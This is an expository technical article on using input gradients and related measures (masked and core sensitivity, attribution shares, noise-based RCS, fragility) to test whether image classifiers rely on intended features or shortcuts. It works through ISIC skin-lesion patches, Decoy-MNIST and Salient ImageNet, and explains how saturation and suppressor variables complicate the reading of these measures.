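# Using input-gradient sensitivity to test whether a model has learned the intended core features

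## Core features, shortcuts and the input gradient

An input gradient measures how much a trained model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Machine-learning researchers use it to check whether a model, most often an image classifier, bases its predictions on the part of the input that its designers intended. People mark which parts of each input should and shouldn't matter, and researchers compare the gradient in the two regions. They can also build this comparison into training. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show whether a model relies on the intended parts of the input, as a well-known collection of medical photographs illustrates.

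The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes images of skin lesions for training diagnostic models. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from ISIC for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. A coloured patch, which is a colour calibration chart, appears in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. A model that learns to separate malignant from benign images can therefore classify those 8,973 correctly by using either the lesion or the patch.

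Accuracy on held-back images from the same collection cannot distinguish a model that judges every image by its lesion from one that calls any image with a patch benign and judges only the rest by the lesion. Every patch in the held-back images also sits beside a benign lesion, so the patch rule never produces an error there. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison, between a network trained on all the images and another trained only on images without patches. On the full test set, both scored 0.93 for AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one.

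Changing the images reveals the difference. Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into 361 malignant test images. For a network trained in the usual way, sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it caught) fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

A less demanding check is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test images where the model does worst. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) divided ISIC into benign images with a patch, benign images without one, and malignant images. With plain training, which only minimises average prediction error, the network averaged 77.3% over the three groups, but it scored 96.5% on benign images with a patch and 55.9% on benign images without one. That gap suggests heavy use of the patch but doesn't prove it. The patched images may simply be easier, since Heo and colleagues point out that they show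 the lesion at a consistently smaller scale. ISIC also contains no malignant images with a patch, so worst-group accuracy on ISIC never covers the case that brought sensitivity down to 0.191.

### Core, masked and shortcut features

A *core feature* is a part or property of the input that the designers intend the model to use, here the lesion. A *masked feature* is a part that annotators have marked as one the model should not use. Their marks form a *mask* m, an array the size of the input with 1 on masked features and 0 on core features. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines a shortcut as a feature that, during training, carries information about the label that the core features lack, but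 carries no such information during deployment.

Much of the literature uses "masked" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, but calling a feature masked records a human judgement, while calling it a shortcut makes a factual claim about two sets of data, one of which may not exist yet. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) counts a visual feature as core if it is always part of the object's definition. By that standard, fingers are not a core feature of the class "band aid". But if people keep photographing band-aids on fingers, fingers will keep predicting the label, so they would be a masked feature but not a shortcut.

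A model could also ignore every masked pixel and still rely partly on a shortcut that the masks miss. Nauta and colleagues note that ruler marks appear more often beside malignant lesions than beside benign ones, but the standard ISIC masks cover only the coloured patches. Some shortcuts have no region to mask. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built one by tinting whole images, including the object, with a colour that depended on the class.

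The training data do not determine which features are core, either. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither condition held. Either rule alone classifies every image correctly. Their network learned the corner rule each time they trained it from a new random start, but switched to the other rule when they masked the corners. Nothing about the images makes the corner rule wrong, so the choice of mask reflected the researchers' preference. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a right reason is entirely up to the practitioner.

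### What an input gradient is

A slope is how much one quantity rises when another rises by one unit. An input gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value.

A simple model might have two inputs: x, the irregularity of a lesion's border, and s, the strength of colour where a patch would be. The model computes a score, z = 6s − 2x, and uses the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to convert it into a probability between 0 and 1 that the lesion is benign. For an image with x = 0.6 and s = 0.2, the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Raising s by 0.01 increases the probability to 0.515, a slope of 1.5. Raising x by 0.01 instead lowers the probability to 0.495, a slope of −0.5. The input gradient at this image is the pair (−0.5, 1.5). If an annotator has masked s, the model's *masked sensitivity* is 1.5 and its *core sensitivity* is 0.5, so a small change in the patch changes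 the output three times as much as an equal change in the lesion.

These slopes hold only for small changes to one image. For another image with the same lesion and a vivid patch (x = 0.6, s = 1), the probability of benign is 0.992 and the gradient is about (−0.016, 0.049). Both slopes are about thirty times smaller than before because the logistic curve is nearly flat at this point. Yet the patch still decides the diagnosis, since changing s to 0 lowers the probability to 0.23. Ross and colleagues warn that gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary, where the model's answer flips. In this example, the masked slope is still three times the core slope in magnitude, which is one reason to compare the two regions instead of looking at the masked region alone.

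The example above has two inputs, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and nudging each one in turn would take as many runs of the model. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the slopes used in training neural networks, can compute the slopes for all the inputs in one backward pass. For the first image above, it starts at the output, where the logistic curve rises by 0.25 per unit of score at a score of 0. The score rises by 6 per unit of s and falls by 2 per unit of x. Multiplying along each path gives slopes of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for s and 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5 for x, the same as before.

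In a deep network, the program repeats the same step at each layer, working back from the output to the input. It multiplies the slopes it has so far by the layer's weights, then by the slope of the nonlinear function that feeds that layer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) gives the full recursion. Ordinary training uses the slopes found along the way to adjust the weights. To get an input gradient, the program carries them one layer further, to the pixels, and leaves the weights unchanged.

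### Three questions in one phrase

The claim that a model "has learned the core features" can mean three things: that the model *represents* them, so that its internal activations carry information about the lesion; that its predictions *rely* on them, so that a different lesion would get a different prediction; or that it will *still work* when the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The skin-lesion experiments show that one of these can be true of a model while another is false.

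When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the patches in benign test images, specificity, the share of benign lesions the network recognised, fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The network still classified most of these images correctly, so it evidently had usable information about the skin itself. But it also relied on the patch strongly enough to miss most malignant lesions shown with one. A model can therefore represent a core feature and use it when no shortcut is available, even if a shortcut overrides that feature in other images.

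Nauta and colleagues then painted over the patches in the training images and trained a new network. Removing patches from test images now made almost no difference (specificity went from 0.999 to 0.993), but inserting them into malignant images still cut sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. The new network had no patched training images from which to learn that a patch means benign. To check whether the patches were hiding something important, they painted skin over the same areas, which did not cause similar drops. They tentatively suggest that the network responds unreliably to an object unlike anything in its training data. Taking the shortcut out of the training data did not produce a model that works when patches appear in new places.

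Dembinsky and colleagues measure robustness and reliance separately. They measure robustness as accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They measure reliance as the difference between the model's accuracy when shown only the object and its accuracy when shown only the shortcut. They also distinguish both from plausibility, which is whether a map of the model's important pixels matches the region a person would have marked; such a match is not evidence of robustness or reliance.

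An input gradient most directly measures how much a model relies on a feature, because it predicts how the output changes when the feature changes. This prediction covers only small changes to the images that have been checked. The gradient gives no information about what a network represents but does not use in its output. It gives only indirect evidence about whether the model will still perform well when a shortcut stops working, since adding or removing a patch is not a small change.

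### The test and its two uses

For each image, researchers compute the input gradient, split it according to the mask, and compare the sizes of the two parts. They usually take large core sensitivity and small masked sensitivity as a sign that the model relies on the core features.

Heo and colleagues use the comparison to measure trained models and work out why some training methods succeed where others fail. Ross and colleagues instead add a penalty on masked sensitivity to the training loss, so that the network learns to keep it low. The penalty is meant to shift the network from the shortcut to the core features, but it may not. Ghitu and colleagues treat this as a question to test, because a network that has become insensitive to its whole input would also have low masked sensitivity. The penalty also makes masked sensitivity less useful as a measurement. Once training has pushed it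 down, a low value mostly confirms that the penalty worked, and evidence of a change in reliance has to come from elsewhere.

### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments use one or more of the following datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Suspect feature | What the mask covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST, corner patch | Name a handwritten digit | Small grey square in a random corner, with a shade that encodes the digit in training | The square |
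| Decoy-MNIST, half-image | Name a handwritten digit | Decoy half beside the digit, with a colour that encodes the digit in training | The decoy half |
| ISIC | Malignant or benign skin lesion | Coloured patch in about half of the benign images | The patch, where there is one |
| Plant phenotyping | Healthy or diseased leaf | Agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf | The background |
| Salient ImageNet | Name the object in a photograph | Backgrounds and neighbouring objects | Regions that crowd workers judged not to be part of the object |

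The two versions of Decoy-MNIST use such different decoys that a score on one does not indicate how a method will do on the other. In the corner-patch version, by Ross and colleagues, the decoy is a four-by-four-pixel square with a random shade at test time. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on a test with ordinary digits. Heo and colleagues found that version too easy for comparing methods, so they built one in which the decoy takes up half the image, swaps sides with the digit at random, and indicates a wrong digit at test time. A network with plain training scored 15.1% on this half-image version, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

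Rieger and colleagues made the ISIC masks automatically, by cutting each image into segments and selecting those whose colour was far from typical skin tones. The masks are usable but inexact. Nauta and colleagues found that some left part of a patch uncovered, and had to enlarge them.

The plant images come from *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). They show discs of sugar beet leaf, some healthy and some inoculated with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots, yet a network using hyperspectral images (which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph) reached 99% accuracy. This was suspiciously high, and maps of the network's important pixels suggested that it relied on the agar in the background. Heo and colleagues break this shortcut at test time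 by replacing the background with a constant average value. Because they break the shortcut in every test image here and in Decoy-MNIST, the groups they use for worst-group accuracy are just the labels, two for plants and ten for digits.

Salient ImageNet differs from the other datasets in that nobody planted or discovered a particular shortcut in it. Singla and Feizi took a network trained to resist small adversarial changes and picked the five internal units that contributed most to each of 232 object classes. For each unit, five crowd workers looked at the images that activated it most and voted on whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious. Maps of where each unit is active then serve as soft-edged masks for 52,521 images, so the outlines come from the network rather than from the crowd workers.

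In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the scheme to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and had workers check whether the masks still picked out the same feature on further images. Core masks passed in 96% of cases and spurious masks in 87%, so the spurious masks, which mark what a model should ignore, are less reliable. In 15 classes, the workers judged all five units spurious, so those classes have no core region to compare with.

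## How sensitivity to masked and core features is measured

From a trained network, an image and a mask, researchers have to reduce thousands of gradient values to one or two numbers. They do this in several ways, two of which can rank the same pair of networks differently. The disagreement comes partly from real differences between the networks and partly from how the numbers are calculated.

### The size of the gradient in each region

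Let f(x) be the model's output for an image x, ∇f(x) its input gradient, and m the mask, with 1 on masked inputs and 0 on core inputs. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so m ⊙ ∇f(x) keeps the gradient entries for masked inputs and sets the rest to zero. The bars ‖ ‖ denote the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

masked sensitivity = ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖

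core sensitivity = ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖

masked-to-core ratio = ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖ / ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖

An image with four inputs might have two masked inputs, with slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, and two core inputs, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.8. Masked sensitivity is then √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, core sensitivity is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the ratio of masked to core sensitivity is 0.5.

The norm is the most that a small step can raise the output per unit of step length. For example, moving the two masked inputs by 0.006 and 0.008 is a step of length 0.01. It raises the output by 0.3 × 0.006 + 0.4 × 0.008 = 0.005, more than any other step of that length in the masked region. So a ratio of 0.5 means that the most effective small change to the masked region moves the output half as far as the most effective change of equal length to the core.

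To summarise a dataset, Heo and colleagues take medians over its images:

s₁ = median of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖

s₂ = median of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖ / ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖

Both values should be close to zero if a training method works. A median suits ratios because an image with almost no core sensitivity has a very large ratio, which would dominate a mean.

The brackets in the formula for s₂ do not show whether it is the median of the per-image ratios or the ratio of the two medians, and these can differ a lot. Suppose three images have masked sensitivities of 1, 2 and 9 and core sensitivities of 10, 1 and 3. The per-image ratios are 0.1, 2 and 3, so their median is 2. The ratio of the median sensitivities is 2/3, or about 0.67. The model therefore appears more sensitive to the masked region than to the core under the first calculation, but less sensitive under the second.

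In the ISIC collection described earlier, 12,831 of the 21,804 images have no patch, so their masks are empty and their masked sensitivity is exactly zero for any network. Because these are more than half of the images, the median, s₁, would also be zero over the whole collection. On ISIC, s₁ is therefore informative only over the images with a patch. Heo and colleagues did not face this problem because they computed s₁ and s₂ on half-image Decoy-MNIST, where every image has a decoy.

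Soft-edged masks, like those of Salient ImageNet, cause a smaller problem. A pixel with m = 0.5 counts at half strength in both regions. Because the norm squares each entry, each region includes only a quarter of that pixel's squared slope, so the two together include half.

### The share of attribution in a region

An attribution method gives each input a score for its part in the output. The input gradient is one such method, and another multiplies each slope by the value of the input. Researchers who compare attribution methods usually report the share of the total score that falls in the intended region. If aᵢ is the score of input i, and no score is negative, then

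core share = Σ (1 − mᵢ) aᵢ / Σ aᵢ

and the masked share is whatever remains.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this fraction relevance mass accuracy, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) calls it importance mass accuracy. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* uses a version called the energy-based pointing game, which counts only positive scores and treats everything inside a box around the object as core.

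In the four-input example, the masked inputs account for 0.7 of the 2.1 units of absolute slope, or one third. With squared slopes, they account for 0.25 of 1.25, or 20%. For a single image, the squared share carries the same information as the masked-to-core ratio r, since it equals r²/(1 + r²).

How a measure treats signs can change the result more than whether it uses absolute or squared slopes. Suppose the last core slope were −0.8, so that raising this input lowered the output. Neither norm would change, and the masked share of absolute slope would still be one third. The energy-based pointing game would drop the negative slope, leaving 0.7 masked and 0.6 core, so the masked share would rise to 54%. Adding the slopes with their signs would give a total of 0.5, so the masked "share" would be 140%.

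*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values to find where attribution falls, regardless of direction. It also computes the share for each image before averaging, so that images with large scores don't dominate. An appendix uses a second measure that has the same name but draws the regions differently, and it cautions against comparing the two numerically. The same name is even less likely to refer to the same measure in different papers.

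The core share of attribution doesn't depend on how much of the core a model uses. It is 1 even if all the attribution falls on a few core pixels. *XAI-TRIS* counts this as an advantage, because a model that needs only some of the relevant pixels is no less correct if it ignores the rest.

Other scores ignore the sizes of the attributions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also defines a rank accuracy, which for a core of K pixels is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that are core. The four-input image gets a perfect score because its two steepest slopes are both core, even though a third of the total absolute slope is on masked inputs.

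Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, count active pixels in the masked region instead. They set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and apply a threshold α:

WR = (number of masked inputs with a score above α) / (number of masked inputs)

WR stands for "wrong reason". Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting α to the average score over all test images. If the four-input image were the whole test set, dividing by the largest slope would give scores of 0.375, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with an average of 0.66. Neither masked input scores above that average, so WR is 0, the best possible value. They point out that a low WR doesn't show that a model uses the right reasons. In this example, it also doesn't show that the masked inputs have little influence.

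Dembinsky and colleagues use importance mass only as a measure of plausibility, not of reliance.

### Output scale and region size

The table below shows how the gradient measures respond to three changes in the four-input example.

| Change | Masked sensitivity | Masked-to-core ratio | Masked share of absolute slope | Masked share of squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
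| Output multiplied by 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| Four times as many masked inputs, same slopes | 1 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Four times as many masked inputs, slopes a quarter as large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% | 6% |

Multiplying a model's outputs by 10 multiplies its masked sensitivity by 10 but doesn't change the ratio or the shares. If the outputs are class scores and the classifier picks the highest, its predictions don't change either. Masked sensitivities are therefore hard to compare between separately trained networks, because one may produce larger scores than the other.

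Heo and colleagues note that when importance scores have no fixed scale, training can lower a penalty on masked sensitivity by shrinking the gradient everywhere. Rao and colleagues test a version of the penalty that removes the effect of scale by first dividing each attribution map by its largest absolute value.

A ratio has the opposite weakness of hiding the absolute size of the sensitivities. A network with sensitivities of 0.0005 and 0.001 has the same ratio as one with 5 and 10, although small changes to any part of the image would barely change the first network's output.

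Region size affects every measure in the table. If all pixels had slopes of the same size, the masked-to-core ratio would be the square root of the ratio of pixel counts, and the masked share would be the masked fraction of the image. The corner patch in Decoy-MNIST covers 16 of 784 pixels, so equal slopes would give a ratio of √(16/768) = 0.14 and a share of 2%. In the half-image version, equal slopes would give a ratio of 1 and a share of 50%. For a background that fills 90% of a photograph, the ratio would be 3 and the share 90%.

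A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that a typical masked slope is half the size of a typical core slope on the half-image version, but about 3.5 times its size on the corner-patch version.

One remedy is to average over pixels. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attribution methods on time series, includes a score that converts each attribution to standard deviations from the map's mean, then averages over the region. It also has ranking scores that correct for region size. WR divides by the number of masked inputs for a similar effect.

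But averaging isn't always the right correction. In the last row of the table, the masked region has four times as many inputs with slopes a quarter as large, so brightening the whole region by a fixed amount changes the output exactly as much as before. The share of absolute slope stays at 33%, while the ratio halves and an average over pixels would fall to a quarter of its previous value. The total effect matters more than the effect per pixel when the concern is that a whole patch will appear or disappear, while the average is more informative about scattered changes to individual pixels.

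### Which output to differentiate

A classifier has several outputs, and papers differ on which one they call f. With two classes, all the usual choices depend on a single score z, also called the logit, which the logistic function turns into the probability p of the first class. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the probability is

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which for two classes is log p + log(1 − p). The slope of log p with respect to z is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. The slope of log(1 − p) is −p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = −p. Adding the two gives

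∇[log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) ∇z

which is zero at p = 0.5, however steeply the logit depends on the masked inputs.

The penalty in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* uses the gradient of the classification loss. If the first class is correct, the loss is −log p and its gradient is −(1 − p)∇z. If the second class is correct, the loss is −log(1 − p) and its gradient is p∇z. In both cases, the size of the multiplier on ∇z is the probability the model gives the wrong class, so the gradient approaches zero when the model is confident and correct.

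The table shows how the choice of output affects masked sensitivity in the skin-lesion model from the previous section, z = 6s − 2x. Masked sensitivity here is the size of the slope for the patch colour s, given for the same two images as before.

| Output | Size of the multiplier on ∇z | Faint patch, p = 0.5 | Vivid patch, p = 0.992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 1.5 | 0.05 |
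| Summed log-probabilities | \|1 − 2p\| | 0 | 5.9 |
| Loss, if the lesion is benign | 1 − p | 3 | 0.05 |
| Loss, if the lesion is malignant | p | 3 | 5.95 |

The model bases its diagnosis on the vivid patch, but the loss gradient in the patch is very small when the lesion is benign. Every patched training image in ISIC is benign, so a penalty on that gradient has almost no effect on the images where the model uses the shortcut most successfully.

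Training could make this worse. Doubling all the model's scores would leave every prediction unchanged but cut the loss-based masked sensitivity on the benign image with the vivid patch from 0.049 to 0.0008. A penalty based on the summed log-probabilities has a different problem. It is zero where the two classes are equally likely, so a network can lower it by becoming less confident.

Ross and colleagues chose the summed version after comparing it experimentally with the log-probability of the predicted class. The results were comparable, but those from the summed version were slightly more stable, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary. Ross and colleagues also observed that gradients of the probability are sharpest near the boundary, while gradients of log-probabilities are more consistent within each class's region.

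For one image and two classes, the masked-to-core ratio is the same whichever output is differentiated, because every gradient is a multiple of ∇z. The ratio is 3 in every cell of the table except the one with a zero, where both slopes are zero and the ratio is undefined. The median of per-image ratios doesn't depend on the output either, but the ratio of medians can, because the multiplier differs between images and so affects which images determine the medians.

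With more than two classes, even the ratio for one image can change. Each class k has its own score zₖ and probability pₖ, and for K classes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is

Σₖ (1 − K pₖ) ∇zₖ

The score for one class might depend mainly on the decoy and the score for another mainly on the digit, so a reported ratio is hard to interpret unless the paper names the output. The choice can vary within a paper. Ghitu and colleagues define f as the scores from a network's last layer, but in their text experiments they take the gradient of the loss.

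### Accuracy under noise

When the attributions are gradients, all the measures so far describe the effect of a vanishingly small change to the input. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, instead add visible random noise to either the object or the background and count how often the model still gives the right answer. They reason that if a model ignores a region, noise there should barely reduce its accuracy.

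Their images come with hand-drawn object masks, and they use seven noise levels with ten random draws at each. With a_bg for accuracy when the noise is in the background, a_fg for accuracy when it is on the object, and ā for the average of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* adapts this to core masks and renames it relative core sensitivity:

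RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

*Core accuracy* is accuracy with noise everywhere except the core, which leaves only the core intact. *Spurious accuracy* is accuracy with noise on the core. Both sensitivity scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise elsewhere does.

For one network with plain training, the paper reports a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The gap is 39.90 points and the average is 32.07%, so RCS is 39.90/(2 × 32.07) = 0.62. The paper reports 0.624, averaged over four training runs.

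The denominator adjusts for the fact that some models tolerate noise better than others. A model that hardly reacts to noise anywhere will have two high accuracies and a small gap, even if it depends mostly on the object. The formula therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy, ā. If ā is 32.07%, the two accuracies must add up to 64.14%, so the gap is largest when they are 64.14% and 0%. If ā is above 50%, the gap is largest when core accuracy is 100% and spurious accuracy is 2ā − 1, which gives a gap of 2(1 − ā). The denominator is thus twice the smaller of ā and 1 − ā.

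When mean accuracy is above 50%, RCS also equals the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum. Suppose one model has accuracies of 95% and 91%, and another has 60% and 56%. Both gaps are 4 points, but noise on the core nearly doubles the first model's errors, from 5% to 9%, giving an RCS of 0.29. The second model's errors rise only from 40% to 44%, giving an RCS of 0.05.

The correction becomes unstable when accuracies are close to 0% or 100%. For example, accuracies of 99.5% and 99.0% give an RCS of 0.33, but on a thousand test images they would differ by only five correct predictions. It's safer to read RCS together with the two accuracies used to calculate it.

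Region size also matters for noise, because giving every pixel the same amount puts more total noise into a larger region. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their analysis with the total noise fixed and got similar results. They also define a version of RFS for single images, which replaces the two accuracies with the probability of the correct class.

RCS also depends on the size of the core region. The original core masks often missed parts of the object, so the researchers enlarged them by *dilation*, which replaces each mask value with the highest value in the surrounding 5-by-5 square. They repeated this 15 times, which extended the core region by up to 30 pixels in every direction. A single core pixel therefore grows into a 61-by-61 square, about 7% of a 224-by-224 image. The non-core region is everything outside this enlarged core, which keeps overlap between the two regions low.

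Dilating the mask keeps noise meant for the background from damaging the object, but it also counts nearby background as core. For example, the enlarged mask for a band-aid may include much of the finger beside it, and a model that recognises the band-aid partly by the finger would then have a higher RCS.

The type of noise also affects the result. Moayeri and colleagues chose random pixel noise because it preserves the content of the image. But a large patch of plain colour keeps almost the same average colour under this noise, so a model could still use the patch as a shortcut and have high core accuracy.

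The reliance measure of Dembinsky and colleagues avoids this problem, because it removes the rest of the image altogether. They call it foreground preference:

Φ = (accuracy with only the object visible) − (accuracy with only the shortcut visible)

This requires images in which researchers can separate the object from the shortcut, which is why they built their own dataset. It also gives the model inputs very unlike its training images, so low accuracy might reflect how unusual they are as well as a lack of reliance.

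### How much the gradient itself can change

A masked slope can be zero at one image and steep at a nearly identical one. Ghitu and colleagues use the term *fragility* for how far the gradient can move within a set range. Fragility is at most δ if

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ within distance ε of x

If δ is zero, the model is exactly linear within that range.

Checking every x′ is impossible, so they compute a certified interval for each slope: a lower limit η^L and an upper limit η^U that provably contain the slope for every allowed change. They then compare the widths of these intervals in the two regions:

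κ_m = ‖η^U − η^L‖ over the masked inputs, when only masked inputs change

κ_(1−m) = ‖η^U − η^L‖ over the core inputs, when only core inputs change

fragility ratio = κ_m / κ_(1−m)

They take a low ratio, together with a low κ_m, as a sign that a model prioritizes core features. At one point they invert the ratio to core over masked, but the heading over their results and their preference for low values both fit masked over core. They also describe κ once as an average width and once as a norm. The difference affects comparisons between regions of different sizes, since a norm, unlike an average, grows with the number of pixels.

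Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies both widths by 10 and leaves the ratio unchanged. However, certified intervals are usually wider than the true range of slopes, by an amount that can differ between the two regions. Each width is a valid upper limit, but dividing one upper limit by another doesn't give an upper limit on the true ratio.

Fragility also differs from sensitivity because it measures how much a slope can vary, not how large it is. For example, suppose a model with one masked input s and one core input x has the output f = 5s + x². The masked slope is 5 everywhere, so its interval has no width and κ_m = 0. The core slope is 2x, which at x = 0.5 ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 if x can move by 0.1 in either direction, so κ_(1−m) = 0.4. The fragility ratio is 0, the best possible value, even though the model is five times as sensitive to the masked input as to the core one at x = 0.5.

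### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it needs | Size of the change it describes | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked sensitivity (s₁) | Mask, input gradient, a stated output | Infinitesimal | Low: little reliance on masked features |
| Masked-to-core ratio (s₂) | The same | Infinitesimal | Low: more reliance on core than on masked features |
| Core share (importance mass, energy-based pointing game) | Mask, attribution map, a rule for signs | Infinitesimal if the attributions are gradients | High: the model's attention is on the core |
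| WR | Mask, attribution map, threshold | Infinitesimal if the attributions are gradients | Low: little activity in the masked region |
| RFS and RCS | Mask, labels, accuracy under noise in each region | Finite: noise of a chosen strength | High: more reliance on core features |
| Foreground preference (Φ) | Labels, images showing only the object or only the shortcut | Finite: removal of everything else | High: more reliance on the object |
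| Fragility ratio | Mask, the network's weights, certified limits on its slopes | Change in an infinitesimal slope over a finite range | Low, with low κ_m: masked features suppressed and core features favoured |

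## What mathematics shows about reading an input gradient

Simple functions show that the size of a gradient does not always track how much a model relies on a feature, although people usually interpret these measures as if it did. A model can depend entirely on a masked feature whose gradient is almost zero, and it can have a large gradient on a masked feature whose use is justified.

### Saturation

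The one-input model f(x) = tanh(10x) rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and the factor of 10 squeezes most of the rise into a narrow band around zero. At x = 1 the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.00000008, yet changing x to −1 reverses the output's sign. The curve has *saturated*, meaning it has gone flat, so the slope at x = 1 doesn't reflect the rise around zero.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common nonlinear function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, so its slope at x = 2 is zero.

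In the earlier skin-lesion model, saturation shrank both slopes by the same factor, so the masked-to-core ratio still showed the model's reliance on the patch. The ratio can miss such reliance when only the masked feature saturates. Suppose f = tanh(10s) + 0.5x, and the sign of f gives the class. The masked feature s is always 1 or −1, and the core feature x lies between −1 and 1. The ratio is about 0.00000016 for every image, but s determines every prediction because the core term never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, while the masked term is always close to 1 or −1.

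A gradient penalty could push a network towards this kind of solution. If the model used tanh(s) instead of tanh(10s), the masked slope would be 0.42 and s would still decide every class. Switching to the steeper tanh(10s) cuts that slope by a factor of about five million without changing any predictions. The penalty alone doesn't rule out this solution, but whether real training reaches it is an empirical question.

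Saturation can also cause tests that remove a feature to miss a model's reliance on it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. If one input is a patch and the other is evidence from the lesion, deleting the patch has no effect when both are present, but the patch alone raises the output from 0 to 1 when the lesion evidence is absent. A test for reliance therefore needs images in which the core evidence is missing or supports the opposite class, such as the malignant images into which Nauta and colleagues inserted patches.

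### Suppressor variables

Let the label y be 1 or −1. A core input is the label plus noise, x₁ = y + n, and a masked input is the noise alone, x₂ = n. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. Its slopes are 1 and −1, so the masked-to-core ratio is 1, although x₂ alone predicts y no better than chance. A variable like x₂, which carries no information about the label but helps remove noise from another input, is called a *suppressor*. The example goes back to *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014).

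Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest how suppressors arise in practice. If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, a model can still use age to judge whether a reading is unusually high, because normal blood pressure depends on age. Lighting can also be a suppressor in photographs. The colour charts in the ISIC images would be suppressors rather than a shortcut if they appeared equally often beside benign and malignant lesions, since a network could use them to correct the colour of the skin.

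Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best classifier when the two inputs share only part of their noise. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the weights satisfy

|w₂| / |w₁| = |c| σ₁ / σ₂

This is also the masked-to-core ratio, since the gradient of a linear model is its weights. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the ratio is 0.8 and the classifier is right 95.2% of the time. A penalty that forced the masked slope to zero would leave only x₁, and accuracy would fall to 84.1%. The ratio also depends on units. Using units that halve the recorded values of x₂ would double the ratio to 1.6 without changing any prediction.

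In this example, the gradient correctly shows that the model relies on x₂, at least in the sense that changing x₂ alone changes the output. It would be a mistake to treat that reliance as a fault. Haufe and colleagues also question what "using a feature" means here. When the noise is perfectly shared, the output is statistically independent of x₂. If the noise changed at its source, both inputs would change together and the output would stay the same.

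A suppressor is safe to use only while its noise is shared with the other input. If x₂ recorded unrelated noise n′ after deployment, the output would be y + n − n′, which has twice the noise variance of x₁ alone. Designers who expect this could reasonably mask x₂ and accept the loss of accuracy.

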